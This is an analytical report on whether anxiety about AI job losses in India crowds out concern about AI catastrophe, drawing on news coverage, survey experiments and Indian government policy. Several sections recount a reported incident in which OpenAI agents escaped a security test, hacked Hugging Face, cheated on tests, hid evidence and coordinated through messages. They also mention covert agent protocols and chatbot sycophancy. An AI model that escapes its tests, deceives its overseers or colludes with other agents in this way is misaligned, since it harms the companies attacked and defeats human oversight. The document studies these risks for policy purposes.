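Several features of the study could make job loss look less prominent than it was. The researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they had shortlisted across the six countries, mainly because of missing pages and paywalls. Business newspapers, which are the most likely to report on IT employment, often charge for access. The search terms also favoured stories about misuse, since they included "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "autonomous weapon" but no term specific to employment. A story about AI layoffs would still turn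 up if it contained the words "artificial intelligence", but a story about deepfakes could also turn up through the word "deepfake". The study did not include Hindi newspapers or television.

The study's main limitation is that its sample ends in late 2024, before the layoffs at TCS and Oracle. It is good evidence that job loss did not dominate these sites' coverage of AI harms until then, but it can't show what has happened since.

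The best available figure for existential risk comes from *Global Perspectives*, which covers the same period and uses the same news database. Of the 16,312 articles about AI harms that it drew from 27 countries, about 25.3% mentioned economic risks and 7.2% mentioned existential ones, including misalignment and loss of control. India supplied nearly half of the Asian articles that the researchers retrieved, but they do not report its results separately. Asia's share for existential risk was below the 9.0% found in Europe and the Middle East.

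The 7.2% is probably somewhat too high, because a quarter of the harms that GPT-4o classified as existential belonged in other categories. The researchers' printed instructions to the model define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone copied the wrong definition. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name instead, since it found 95% of the existential harms that the human coders had identified.

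Worldwide, about three and a half times as many articles mentioned economic risks from AI as existential ones. Claude users in Anthropic's interviews also raised jobs and the economy more often than existential risk, by a similar ratio. If Indian newspapers also cover economic risks far more than existential ones, they are similar to newspapers in most places.

### Reporting on IT jobs in 2026

The evidence for 2026 consists of individual articles, which can show how outlets treat a subject but not how much they cover it. In August The Week, an English-language magazine, published a special report on what it called a "jobs reset" for young Indians, which it blamed only partly on AI. It suggested that young people develop skills such as critical thinking, and that society drop the stigma attached to manual and field jobs, which AI is less likely to replace. The magazine's summary of the report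 mentions no danger from AI beyond its effect on jobs.

In September the Hindi daily Amar Ujala published an explainer, *Is AI an alarm bell for the IT sector?* (2026). It gave AI a more central role than The Week had, presenting it as a threat to the industry's traditional business model as well as its hiring. The headline and introduction are about jobs and earnings, and the newspaper tagged it with the names of TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and other large employers.

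Reports on Indian IT this year have mostly quoted industry analysts, such as Anuj Sethi of Crisil and Gaurav Vasu of UnearthInsight, though Outlook India interviewed a man laid off by Oracle. None of them had much reason to bring up losing control of AI when a reporter asked about contracts, headcount or the search for a new job.

These articles don't mention other dangers, but that is weak evidence that job worries crowd out concern about them, because a feature about careers would be unlikely to discuss engineered pandemics in any country. A better test is whether Indian outlets cover AI safety news in other articles.

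### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). The news reached India when technology hiring was already weak, which makes the Indian coverage an unusually good test. If worry about jobs left Indian editors with no interest in other AI dangers, we would expect them to have ignored the incident or treated it as a routine hack.

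Indian news outlets covered the safety concerns when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On July 22, the Malayalam outlet Manorama News published a report (2026) with a headline about an AI agent that had gone out of control. The next day, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI says AI agent escaped security test, hacked Hugging Face systems* (2026) gave the company's account, and the newspaper ran an explainer, *The machine that picked its own lock* (2026), on why the escape worried experts. Four days later, it reported in *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* (2026) that the incident had raised new concerns about AI safety.

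Coverage continued as more information came out. In late August, Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) described how the agents had cheated on tests and tried to hide the evidence. A month later, almost ten weeks after the first reports, the newspaper's editorial *AI security needs to get much more robust* (2026) argued that nobody can truly control a system once it starts finding loopholes on its own.

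By then the discussion had grown beyond one incident. On September 14 the Hindi daily Deshbandhu published an editorial, *AI slipping out of human control* (2026), which began with a 2024 Bollywood film about a man who falls in love with a robot. The same day, Business Standard's editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies would find it hard to regulate themselves.

The New Indian Express published a longer argument by Balaraman Ravindran, who had chaired the committee behind India's AI guidelines, and Jayat Joshi. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) assumed that readers had already heard about AI agents breaking out of tests. They described similar incidents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In their view, the debate over whether the machines "went rogue" or merely did what their training rewarded had missed part of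 the cause, namely the economics of AI development, in which companies have raised enormous sums on the promise of artificial general intelligence.

Ravindran and Joshi also drew lessons for India from the incidents, calling for independent checks on AI systems, different levels of access for different users, and compulsory reporting of incidents. They wrote that India's guidelines were thoughtful but that the country still needed experts whose daily job was to measure, monitor and inspect AI. Ravindran's concern about job displacement evidently did not stop him from writing about rogue agents, though he is a specialist and not a typical newspaper reader.

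Indian outlets therefore covered the break-in as a safety matter in at least two languages, and the wider subject stayed in the news until at least the end of September. Three newspapers ran editorials on it. An editorial is better evidence than a web article that a newspaper considers a subject important, because a newspaper runs only a few editorials a day, while a website can always add another story. Some outlets covered both job losses and AI safety. Business Standard tracked IT companies' headcount, and Hindustan Times reported Nasscom's request for government help.

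This is good evidence against the strong claim that job anxiety keeps AI safety out of Indian news. It is less useful for judging the weaker claim that these newspapers would have published even more about safety if the IT industry had been hiring freely. The articles were chosen because they discuss the break-in, so they can't show its share of all AI coverage, and many Indians who watched television reports about layoffs may never have seen any of these articles. The break-in involved misalignment and loss of control but fell far short of a catastrophe, so newspapers that covered it thoroughly might still pay little attention to the risk of mass death.

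The outlets also placed the two subjects in different sections. Hindustan Times filed its main news reports on the break-in under world news, while Amar Ujala put its explainer on IT jobs under India news. Readers could come to see rogue agents as an American company's problem and layoffs as India's. Loss of control might then seem remote even to readers who aren't worried about losing their jobs.

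### Why job stories are so common

Heavy coverage of IT jobs doesn't necessarily mean that the public is preoccupied with them, because the industry produces a steady supply of news. Large IT companies publish results every quarter, usually with headcount figures, and business reporters can plan their coverage weeks ahead. Between results, reporters can write about layoffs and about forecasts from banks and rating agencies. Job sites and staffing firms supply hiring figures and benefit from the publicity.

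News about loss of control has no such regular schedule. Reporters need an incident, an investigation or a striking statement to write about, and most of these come from companies abroad. Hindustan Times published several articles about the break-in in the week after OpenAI's disclosure and another when details of the agents' messages emerged, so its coverage seems to have depended on when new information came out.

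Newspapers also write for the people who buy them. Readers of English-language business pages are more likely than other Indians to work in IT, have a child who hopes to, or own shares in Infosys. A story about hiring at TCS can be useful to all of them, even if they aren't worried about AI. This may help explain why job stories are so common even though Pew found that fewer than a third of Indian adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

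All of this is an inference from the kinds of stories that appear, but researchers could test it. Indian IT companies normally report results in January, April, July and October. If business news drives the coverage, job stories should increase in those months whether or not the public has become more worried. If job stories also crowd out stories about other AI dangers, safety stories should become rarer at the same time. The Hugging Face break-in became public in July and Indian newspapers still covered it, but one case can't settle the matter.

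## What crowding out means and what experiments say about it

Experiments so far give little support to the idea that attention to one danger of AI lowers concern about another, but the best-known ones tested the reverse of the claim about India. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. Other researchers have tested messages about job loss, mostly on Americans and Europeans, but their results are only indirect evidence about fear of catastrophe.

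### A claim about what would have happened otherwise

Crowding out means that people would have been more concerned about catastrophe if there had been no heavy layoffs. Nobody can observe that directly, so a randomised experiment compares people who read an article about layoffs with people who did not. The effect is the first group's average concern about catastrophe minus the second group's. A negative effect means crowding out, and a positive one means complementarity.

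The table shows three invented cases, with average ratings out of 10.

| Concern about jobs, without and with the article | Concern about catastrophe, without and with the article | Effect on concern about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6, then 8 | 5, then 4 | −1: crowding out |
| 6, then 8 | 2, then 2 | 0: low concern that the article did not cause |
| 6, then 8 | 4, then 5 | +1: complementarity |

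Jobs rank first in every row, and people who had read the article put them well ahead in all three cases. A pollster who interviewed only those readers could not tell the cases apart.

If Indians begin to worry about losing control of AI a few years after Americans do, the most likely reason is that the idea took longer to reach them. The delay would count as crowding out only if worry about jobs had caused it.

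### Why attention might be limited

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in risk psychology, people can sustain only so much worry at a time, so when a new threat appears, especially one that is close and vivid, they worry less about other threats even though those are as large as before. Elke Weber applied the hypothesis to climate change in 2006, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. Her example was a group of farmers on the Argentine Pampas who became less worried about politics as they became more worried about the climate, although the political risk had not changed. An Indian equivalent would be an engineer in Bengaluru who hears that her team will shrink, starts calculating how long she could pay the rent, and stops thinking about the rogue AI agents she read about last week.

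*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, places the limit in institutions instead. It describes newspapers, legislatures, courts and charities as "public arenas", each with a carrying capacity. A newspaper has limited pages and reporters, and a parliamentary committee has limited sitting days. Problems compete for this space, and the winners tend to be dramatic, new and easy to fit into existing political arguments. On this account, readers who are able to worry about both layoffs and rogue AI might still hear only about layoffs.

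Jian-Hua Zhu expressed the idea mathematically in *Issue Competition and Attention Distribution* (1992). Building on agenda-setting, the theory that news coverage influences which issues people consider important, Zhu argued that issues gain attention only at one another's expense. If shares of attention must add up to 100% and jobs gain ten percentage points, all other issues together lose ten.

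But even if public attention is strictly zero-sum, the ten points need not come from AI catastrophe or other dangers of AI. They could come from inflation, cricket or a border dispute. An issue that starts with 2% of public attention can lose at most two points, so at least eight of the ten would have to come from somewhere else.

### Climate worry during the pandemic

Covid-19 was an unusual chance to test the finite pool of worry hypothesis, because a frightening new threat reached almost everyone within weeks. If the hypothesis were right, concern about climate change should have dropped sharply.

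Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the first wave of the Covid-19 pandemic. In results published in 2021, they found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19. Surveying the same people twice avoids the problem of comparing two different samples. But the whole country went through the pandemic, so there was no unaffected group to show whether climate concern would otherwise have risen.

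Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, later studied worry and attention separately, using evidence from the United States, Italy and China. Their 2023 paper supported the idea that people have a finite pool of attention. Attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall in the same way.

News of layoffs in India could make people think and talk less about rogue AI without changing how dangerous they would say it is if asked. Answers to open-ended questions would show the change, since they depend on what comes to mind, but ratings on a scale might not show it at all.

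The comparison with climate change has a weakness. By 2020, most British adults had been hearing about climate change for decades and had settled views on it. Fear of an AI catastrophe is newer, and many Indians have never encountered the argument for it, so this fear may be easier to displace than concern about climate change.

### How one worry could strengthen another

The case for complementarity is that learning about one danger of something rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller. A parent who hears that a toy contains lead does not worry less about its loose battery. Similarly, someone who sees colleagues lose work to AI may trust AI companies less on other matters. Job loss and loss of control involve the same technology and often the same companies, so they should be more closely linked than a virus and the climate.

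Events in the United States after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 fit this view. That August, the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In 2021 it had granted the group $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of the most powerful systems. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once argued that extinction talk was a distraction, now says he was wrong, and that people campaigning on present harms and on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's efforts.

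This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT increased interest in everything connected to AI. Present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. An example on the other side is the British summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, where three of the four discussions about risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and only one with harms such as unfairness and threats to democracy. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the rest.

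*From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of the online forum LessWrong, comes closer to the direction of crowding out that matters for India. LessWrong's members have long been preoccupied with existential risk from AI. After ChatGPT appeared, their discussion shifted towards more tangible dangers, but most of them kept writing about the whole range of dangers and they did not split into camps. However, they had accepted the case for worrying about catastrophe years earlier, and most people in India have not accepted it.

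Complementarity might also be stronger in one direction than the other. Someone who fears losing control of AI may want companies to slow the development of more powerful systems, which would also delay many job losses. But a person worried about their job may be satisfied with severance pay or retraining, and neither would make a rogue system easier to stop.

Some campaigners are nevertheless counting on worry about jobs to help reduce catastrophic risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want governments to reduce this risk but argue that campaigns should talk about jobs and children. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers expect people who mobilise over jobs to make AI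 a bigger political issue, and expect this to create demand for laws that also reduce larger risks.

The test does not show that this would happen. Participants had to choose between messages, so it produced a ranking, and nobody measured whether reading about jobs changed their views on extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups also give reason for doubt, because people in them cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

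### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

Each study randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about its immediate dangers, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

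Participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI. In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, which they called capability. They realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (the chance that something would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 included all three measures.

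The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, they could expect three or four false positives if every effect were zero.

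| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
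| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines had their intended effect. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest do not move. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Six of the seven estimates for those harms are positive, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly different from zero after adjustment.

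The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just misses the threshold. People who had read headlines about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower, perhaps because biased hiring software seems minor compared with extinction. But the same headlines seemed, if anything, to make people think immediate harms were more likely, so "distraction" seems a poor description of the two results together.

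Study 3 did not replicate the fall. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as Study 2's. Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect that occurred only in Britain. The most reasonable reading is still that the fall was a chance result or a small effect that depends on the setting.

Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's press release on the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Hoes was right to qualify the claim, because three experiments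 with one type of message can't show that this never happens.

### Why this does not settle the Indian question

The finite-pool hypothesis holds that close and vivid threats draw worry away from remote ones, which is a reason to expect different results in the two directions. If the hypothesis is right, losing a job would distract people from the risk of extinction, but headlines about extinction may not distract them from their jobs.

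Hoes and Gilardi did collect data on whether reading about immediate dangers changes concern about existential ones. Participants who read headlines about immediate dangers also rated existential dangers, and a chart in the article plots their average answers in Study 3. The article's text doesn't estimate how far those headlines raised or lowered the existential ratings. Anyone with basic statistical training could calculate this from the data and code the researchers deposited in a public archive, and doing so would be the easiest useful step in the debate.

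Even that number would not isolate the effect of job loss, which was only one of the immediate harms, along with bias and misinformation. A result for the whole group could hide opposite effects, since reading about deepfakes may make someone more afraid of AI in general, while reading about layoffs may make them think mainly about money. Also, no Indians took part. Americans and Britons had seen a year of prominent extinction warnings by 2024, whereas many Indians had still heard nothing about AI two years later.

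Rating scales are also a poor way to detect limits on attention, because participants never have to choose between dangers. And reading five headlines is a weak substitute for fearing for one's own income for months.

Ratings by individuals also can't show what happens inside newspapers, research funders and ministries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, says the Zurich experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The same question is open for talk of job losses. Hilgartner and Bosk's theory could hold for an Indian ministry even if the finite pool of worry doesn't hold for any of its officials.

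### What messages about job loss do

To test whether worry about jobs displaces other worries, experimenters must first change how much people worry about jobs, which is surprisingly hard. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, possibly because people found it more believable. Support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed.

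Messages about jobs don't reliably increase support for regulation either. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) found that a story about automation did not make Americans want more government intervention, partly because they thought firms were justified in automating. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Heinrich and Witko, 2025), news about technology's effects on either routine or white-collar work had only a modest effect on average on support for regulating AI, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. If that holds in India, software engineers would respond much more strongly than the general public.

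The closest test of the claim about India is by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a speech by a fictional politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic or a balanced speech, and a control group read none. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and wrote two arguments for their view.

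The pessimistic speech raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points. Other arguments against AI did not become rarer across the three countries (P = 0.93), although they should have if worry about jobs crowded out other worries.

The result is more impressive because the question's format made crowding out more likely. Respondents had space for only two arguments, so anyone who used one for jobs had one left for everything else.

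The pessimistic speech increased mentions of job losses most in Italy, by 17.3 points, while other arguments against AI fell there by 5.2 points. In the United States and Germany, those other arguments rose slightly, by amounts that chance could easily explain. The Italian results are consistent with crowding out, but they could also come from the limit of two arguments, or from chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes in each country.

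Among the 8,846 people who made few mistakes in a quiz about the speeches, the pessimistic speech raised mentions of other arguments against AI by 3.4 points, which looks like complementarity. However, the control group had no speech to be quizzed on, so this probably compares the more attentive readers of the speech with a control group of average attentiveness. Attentive people may write fuller answers, which could explain the increase.

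These findings are hard to apply to catastrophic risk, mainly because of how the answers were sorted. An AI model put each argument into one of eight categories, which the researchers merged into four for their main analysis. Existential threats shared a category with surveillance, privacy and misinformation, and the researchers merged that category with general mistrust of AI companies and calls for regulation. If fear of extinction had halved while complaints about privacy rose by the same amount, the published total would not have changed.

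The speeches' effects on policy views had also disappeared when Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. The speeches had not changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job, so the experiment tested the effect of talk about the economy in general more than the effect of the personal fear an Indian programmer might feel after a round of layoffs.

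### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would need face-to-face interviews in Indian languages, as a good survey would, and extra participants from the IT industry. If hardly anyone in the sample has thought about an AI catastrophe, worry about jobs will have almost no concern to displace, and the experiment will find no crowding out whether or not such worry can cause it. The Western experiments did not face this problem, but an Indian one would have to solve it.

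The solution is to explain to some of the participants how people might lose control of AI and what could follow. Half of the participants would first read an article about layoffs at Indian IT companies, and the other half would read an article of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a new railway line. Half of each group would then read a short, plain explanation of the risk, making four groups in all.

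| | No explanation of catastrophe | Explanation of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Railway article | Ordinary level of concern | Effect of the explanation alone |
| Layoffs article | Effect of layoffs on existing concern | Effect of the explanation on people already thinking about jobs |

Suppose the explanation raises concern about catastrophe by 1.0 point among people who read about the railway but only 0.4 among people who read about layoffs. Worry about jobs would then be making people less responsive to the warning, which is probably what most supporters of the claim have in mind. If concern rises by 1.0 in both groups, and the layoffs article has no effect on its own, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

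Two further groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would read an article about AI that mentions neither jobs nor danger, to separate the effect of thinking about work from the effect of thinking about AI. The other would read reassuring evidence on employment. If worry about jobs reduces concern about catastrophe, easing that worry should increase the concern. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) reduced Americans' and Germans' concerns about automation by giving them scientific findings on its likely effects, as reported in *The End of Work Feels Near*. Workers could also receive an estimate of the risk to their own occupation, as in an experiment by Golin and Rauh, where the effects came mostly from people who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought.

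Interviewers would first ask an open-ended question about the dangers of AI, because naming any danger beforehand would influence the answers. They would record mentions of extinction, loss of control and misuse separately. Participants would then rate named dangers, including job loss, which would show whether the article had raised concern about it. Finally, each participant would divide 100 rupees among retraining for laid-off workers, research on AI safety and flood relief. Including flood relief would let people who read about layoffs give more to workers without giving less to AI safety, which would be impossible with only two options.

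The experiment would need a large sample. If 5% of the railway group mentioned catastrophe unprompted, slightly below the share of Claude users worldwide who raised existential risk, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3%. Six groups would require 9,000 people. That is fewer than in either the Zurich experiments or the survey by Battiston and colleagues, but face-to-face interviews cost far more than online ones.

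The results could also fall between the two views. If the layoffs article made people mention catastrophe less often but left their ratings unchanged, India would resemble the countries where Covid-19 took attention from climate change without reducing worry about it. A second interview two months later would show whether any effect lasted. Real layoffs stay in the news for months, so some participants should receive several articles over a few weeks.

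Survey experiments cannot show whether a ministry with a fixed number of officials assigns fewer of them to the risk of losing control of AI when layoffs rise. Researchers would have to look at how the government divides its money, staff and parliamentary time.

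## Jobs and safety in Indian government policy and Parliament

The Indian government has made binding rules on AI misuse, but has responded to worry about jobs mostly with training and optimism. Its guidelines recognise loss of control as a risk, but the subject has received little money and no binding rule of its own. Job worries do not explain this pattern well, because they did not stop the government from acting on deepfakes. The government's budget also suggests that safety research competes for money mainly with computing power, not with help for workers.

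### The Economic Survey on jobs and bioweapons

Economists at the finance ministry publish the Economic Survey, a non-binding advisory review, shortly before each budget. The 2025-26 edition's chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* has 101 numbered paragraphs, with nine in the section on safety and twelve in the section on education and skills. Employment also comes up throughout the rest of the chapter, and three of its six boxes are about work.

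In one box, the economists examine whether growth in American services still creates as many jobs as it used to. They chose the United States because they expect India's service industries to follow a similar path later. They looked at non-supervisory jobs in professional, business and information services between March 2016 and July 2025. After December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, employment in these services responded less to economic growth than before, while the response in the rest of the private sector barely changed. That makes a cause affecting the whole economy unlikely, but it does not rule out one specific to office work, such as a correction after over-hiring during the pandemic. The economists do not claim that AI caused the change.

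The economists begin the safety section with "Lastly, and most importantly", and warn that a motivated person with no formal training could, in principle, combine AI with cheap gene-editing kits to engineer a pathogen. They cite no experiment to support this. They also describe a study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that widely used chatbots approved of users' behaviour far more often than people did, even when the users had harmed someone. Users trusted the approving chatbots more, which gives companies a reason to keep the flaw. This excessive approval is a mild form of misalignment, but the section does not cover loss of control.

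Its recommendations are demanding by Indian standards. The economists want developers' safety tests made public as a "non-negotiable condition", regular tests of worst-case scenarios, protection for whistleblowers, and joint evaluations of risky models with Britain or the United States. Although their main subject was employment, they also warned about an engineered disease. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that worry about jobs displaces concern about safety, although they might have written more about safety if India had less reason to worry about jobs.

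The chapter's most detailed proposal for a new institution, an AI Economic Council, does put jobs first. The council would set the pace at which India adopts AI and sort uses into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". It would judge each use by the state of the data, skills and laws it needs, and by how easily the labour market could adjust. An automated call centre might have to wait because too many people would lose their jobs. The criteria do not include whether a system has passed safety tests.

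Elsewhere, the Survey shows that Indian officials are willing to plan for unlikely disasters. It put the chance of a worst-case global shock linked to AI at 10–20% and warned that the consequences could be worse than those of the 2008 financial crisis, according to Storyboard18's *AI infrastructure risks pose threat to India’s IT job engine* (2026). That scenario threatens the economy and office jobs, not human life.

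### Jobs as a promise

In October 2025, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published its main document on AI and employment, the *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*. The title frames the issue in terms of growth. According to Outlook Money's *India at AI Crossroads*, the roadmap estimates that India's technology sector could gain up to 4 million jobs by 2031 with timely action, or lose more than 1.5 million. That loss would equal about a quarter of the present IT workforce.

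NITI Aayog prepared the roadmap with the industry body Nasscom and the Boston Consulting Group. None of the seven members of the roadmap's expert council represents a trade union. Five are executives at companies that employ many Indian technology or call-centre workers, including Infosys and Tech Mahindra, and the other two come from NITI Aayog and the consultancy. These employers know a lot about which tasks AI can do, but they also benefit if the government treats job losses as a result of workers' skills rather than of employers' decisions.

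Ministers have taken a similar position. The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, describes AI as an opportunity in Free Press Journal's *‘AI Will Become Job Creator For India, Not A Threat’*. In May 2026 the minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, emphasised rising demand for AI jobs, according to Rediff's *India's AI Job Market Sees 20% Growth* (2026). In September the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, called for continuous reskilling and for dialogue between employers and workers, according to Business Standard's *Labour Minister Mandaviya calls for continuous reskilling amid AI boom* (2026).

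Indian officials often talk about employment, but mostly as something AI will provide. The premise that worry about job losses dominates therefore needs correcting in the government's case. If this talk reduces attention to catastrophic risk, optimism about growth is at least as likely a cause as fear of layoffs.

### Loss of control in the AI Governance Guidelines

The November 2025 guidelines treat loss of control more seriously than job losses, at least in their wording. The Government of India's drafting committee listed six main categories of risk, which include "Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety" but not mass unemployment. The closest item is an example of bias, in which someone loses a job because of a decision based on inaccurate data.

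| Part of the guidelines | Job losses | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six main categories of risk | Not included | Malicious uses and threats to national security | Included |
| Recommendations | Training, mainly to widen the use of AI | Police training and standards for authenticating content | Human oversight, especially in critical infrastructure |
| Action plan | Not mentioned | Deepfake detection and content standards | Not mentioned |

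The passage on preventing loss of control is only about 160 words long. In it, the committee recommends that people be able to review and override an AI system's output at critical points. Where a system works too fast for that, as in automated share trading, the committee suggests circuit breakers or other automatic limits. It also wants regular testing and records that investigators can check afterwards.

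The committee also warned that advanced AI systems might communicate through "covert protocols" and cooperate in ways that cause a loss of control. Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face. However, the committee's remedies are better suited to a bank or power company that uses AI than to a laboratory that develops it. For example, having a human approve important decisions does little if the agents have found a way to act without approval.

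As a rule of thumb, the guidelines also tell regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being. They call for an Indian risk assessment system based on empirical evidence of harm. Deepfakes easily meet that standard because they already have identifiable victims, but an AI catastrophe would produce such evidence only when it was too late to prevent. The rule would therefore put catastrophic risk at a disadvantage even if AI had caused no job losses in India.

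The committee gave growth as its reason for regulatory restraint. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", and one of its seven principles puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. It adapted those principles from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which had also recommended tolerance for financial firms' first or one-off AI errors. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) described the guidelines as a significantly changed version of a January 2025 draft. The committee's reasoning does not depend on protecting workers, and a government that feared layoffs above all might have regulated AI more strictly to slow its spread.

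### Where the money goes

The IndiaAI Mission is the government's main programme for developing AI. In March 2024 the cabinet approved a five-year budget for it of about 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million). The budget set aside about 4,563 crore for computing power, 883 crore for skills and 20 crore (0.2% of the total) for "Safe and Trusted AI", the part of the mission that includes the AI Safety Institute.

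Skills received 43 times as much money as safety, but this doesn't necessarily show that jobs come first, because the skills money is not mainly for people whom AI has put out of work. According to the guidelines, India's AI training schemes support more than 500 doctoral students, 8,000 undergraduates and 5,000 postgraduates.

Computing power received more than 220 times as much as safety. Moving 1% of the computing money to safety would have more than tripled the safety budget without taking anything from training. By August 2025, the mission had made over 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, available at subsidised rates. Safety researchers can use these chips too, and the guidelines list safety testing among the reasons to provide them, but the spending is meant to help Indian companies build and use AI.

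Some public money for safety comes from outside that 20 crore. The government funds work on deepfake detection, privacy and cybersecurity at the Indian Institutes of Technology and similar institutions, according to Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework*. This work mostly concerns misuse, so counting it would narrow the gap between spending on skills and spending on safety but wouldn't show any more spending on loss of control.

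### The AI Safety Institute

Under the guidelines, the AI Safety Institute should test AI systems, draft standards, study emerging risks and represent India in the international network of such institutes. It can't block the release of a dangerous model, because the guidelines leave enforcement to each industry's regulators. Partner institutions do much of the research.

The research projects named in the guidelines cover bias, privacy, explainable AI and machine unlearning (making a model forget part of what it learned in training). Explainability could help people keep control of AI, since engineers can correct a system more easily if they understand its decisions. But none of the projects deals directly with autonomous agents that evade their operators, and for now the institute's work is closer to consumer protection than to preventing a catastrophe.

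The institute also had a low profile. The guidelines described it as "recently established" in November 2025, but the Economic Survey still called it "proposed" the following January. If the finance ministry's economists did not know it existed, it can't have influenced them much.

Jobs and safety could compete for money inside this institute, because its remit includes forecasting AI's effects on labour as well as on privacy and online safety. The salary of an economist hired to estimate layoffs might otherwise have paid for someone to test agents, and the budget is so small that one or two such decisions would matter. Still, the list of projects suggests that the institute gave bias and privacy, neither of which is about employment, priority over work on control.

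### The Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The series began at Bletchley in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit. The organisers divided the Delhi summit's work into seven themes. One, on human capital, covered jobs and skills, and another covered safe and trusted AI. The other five were inclusion, science, resilience and efficiency, access to computing and data, and economic development. Jobs and safety therefore had equal standing among the themes.

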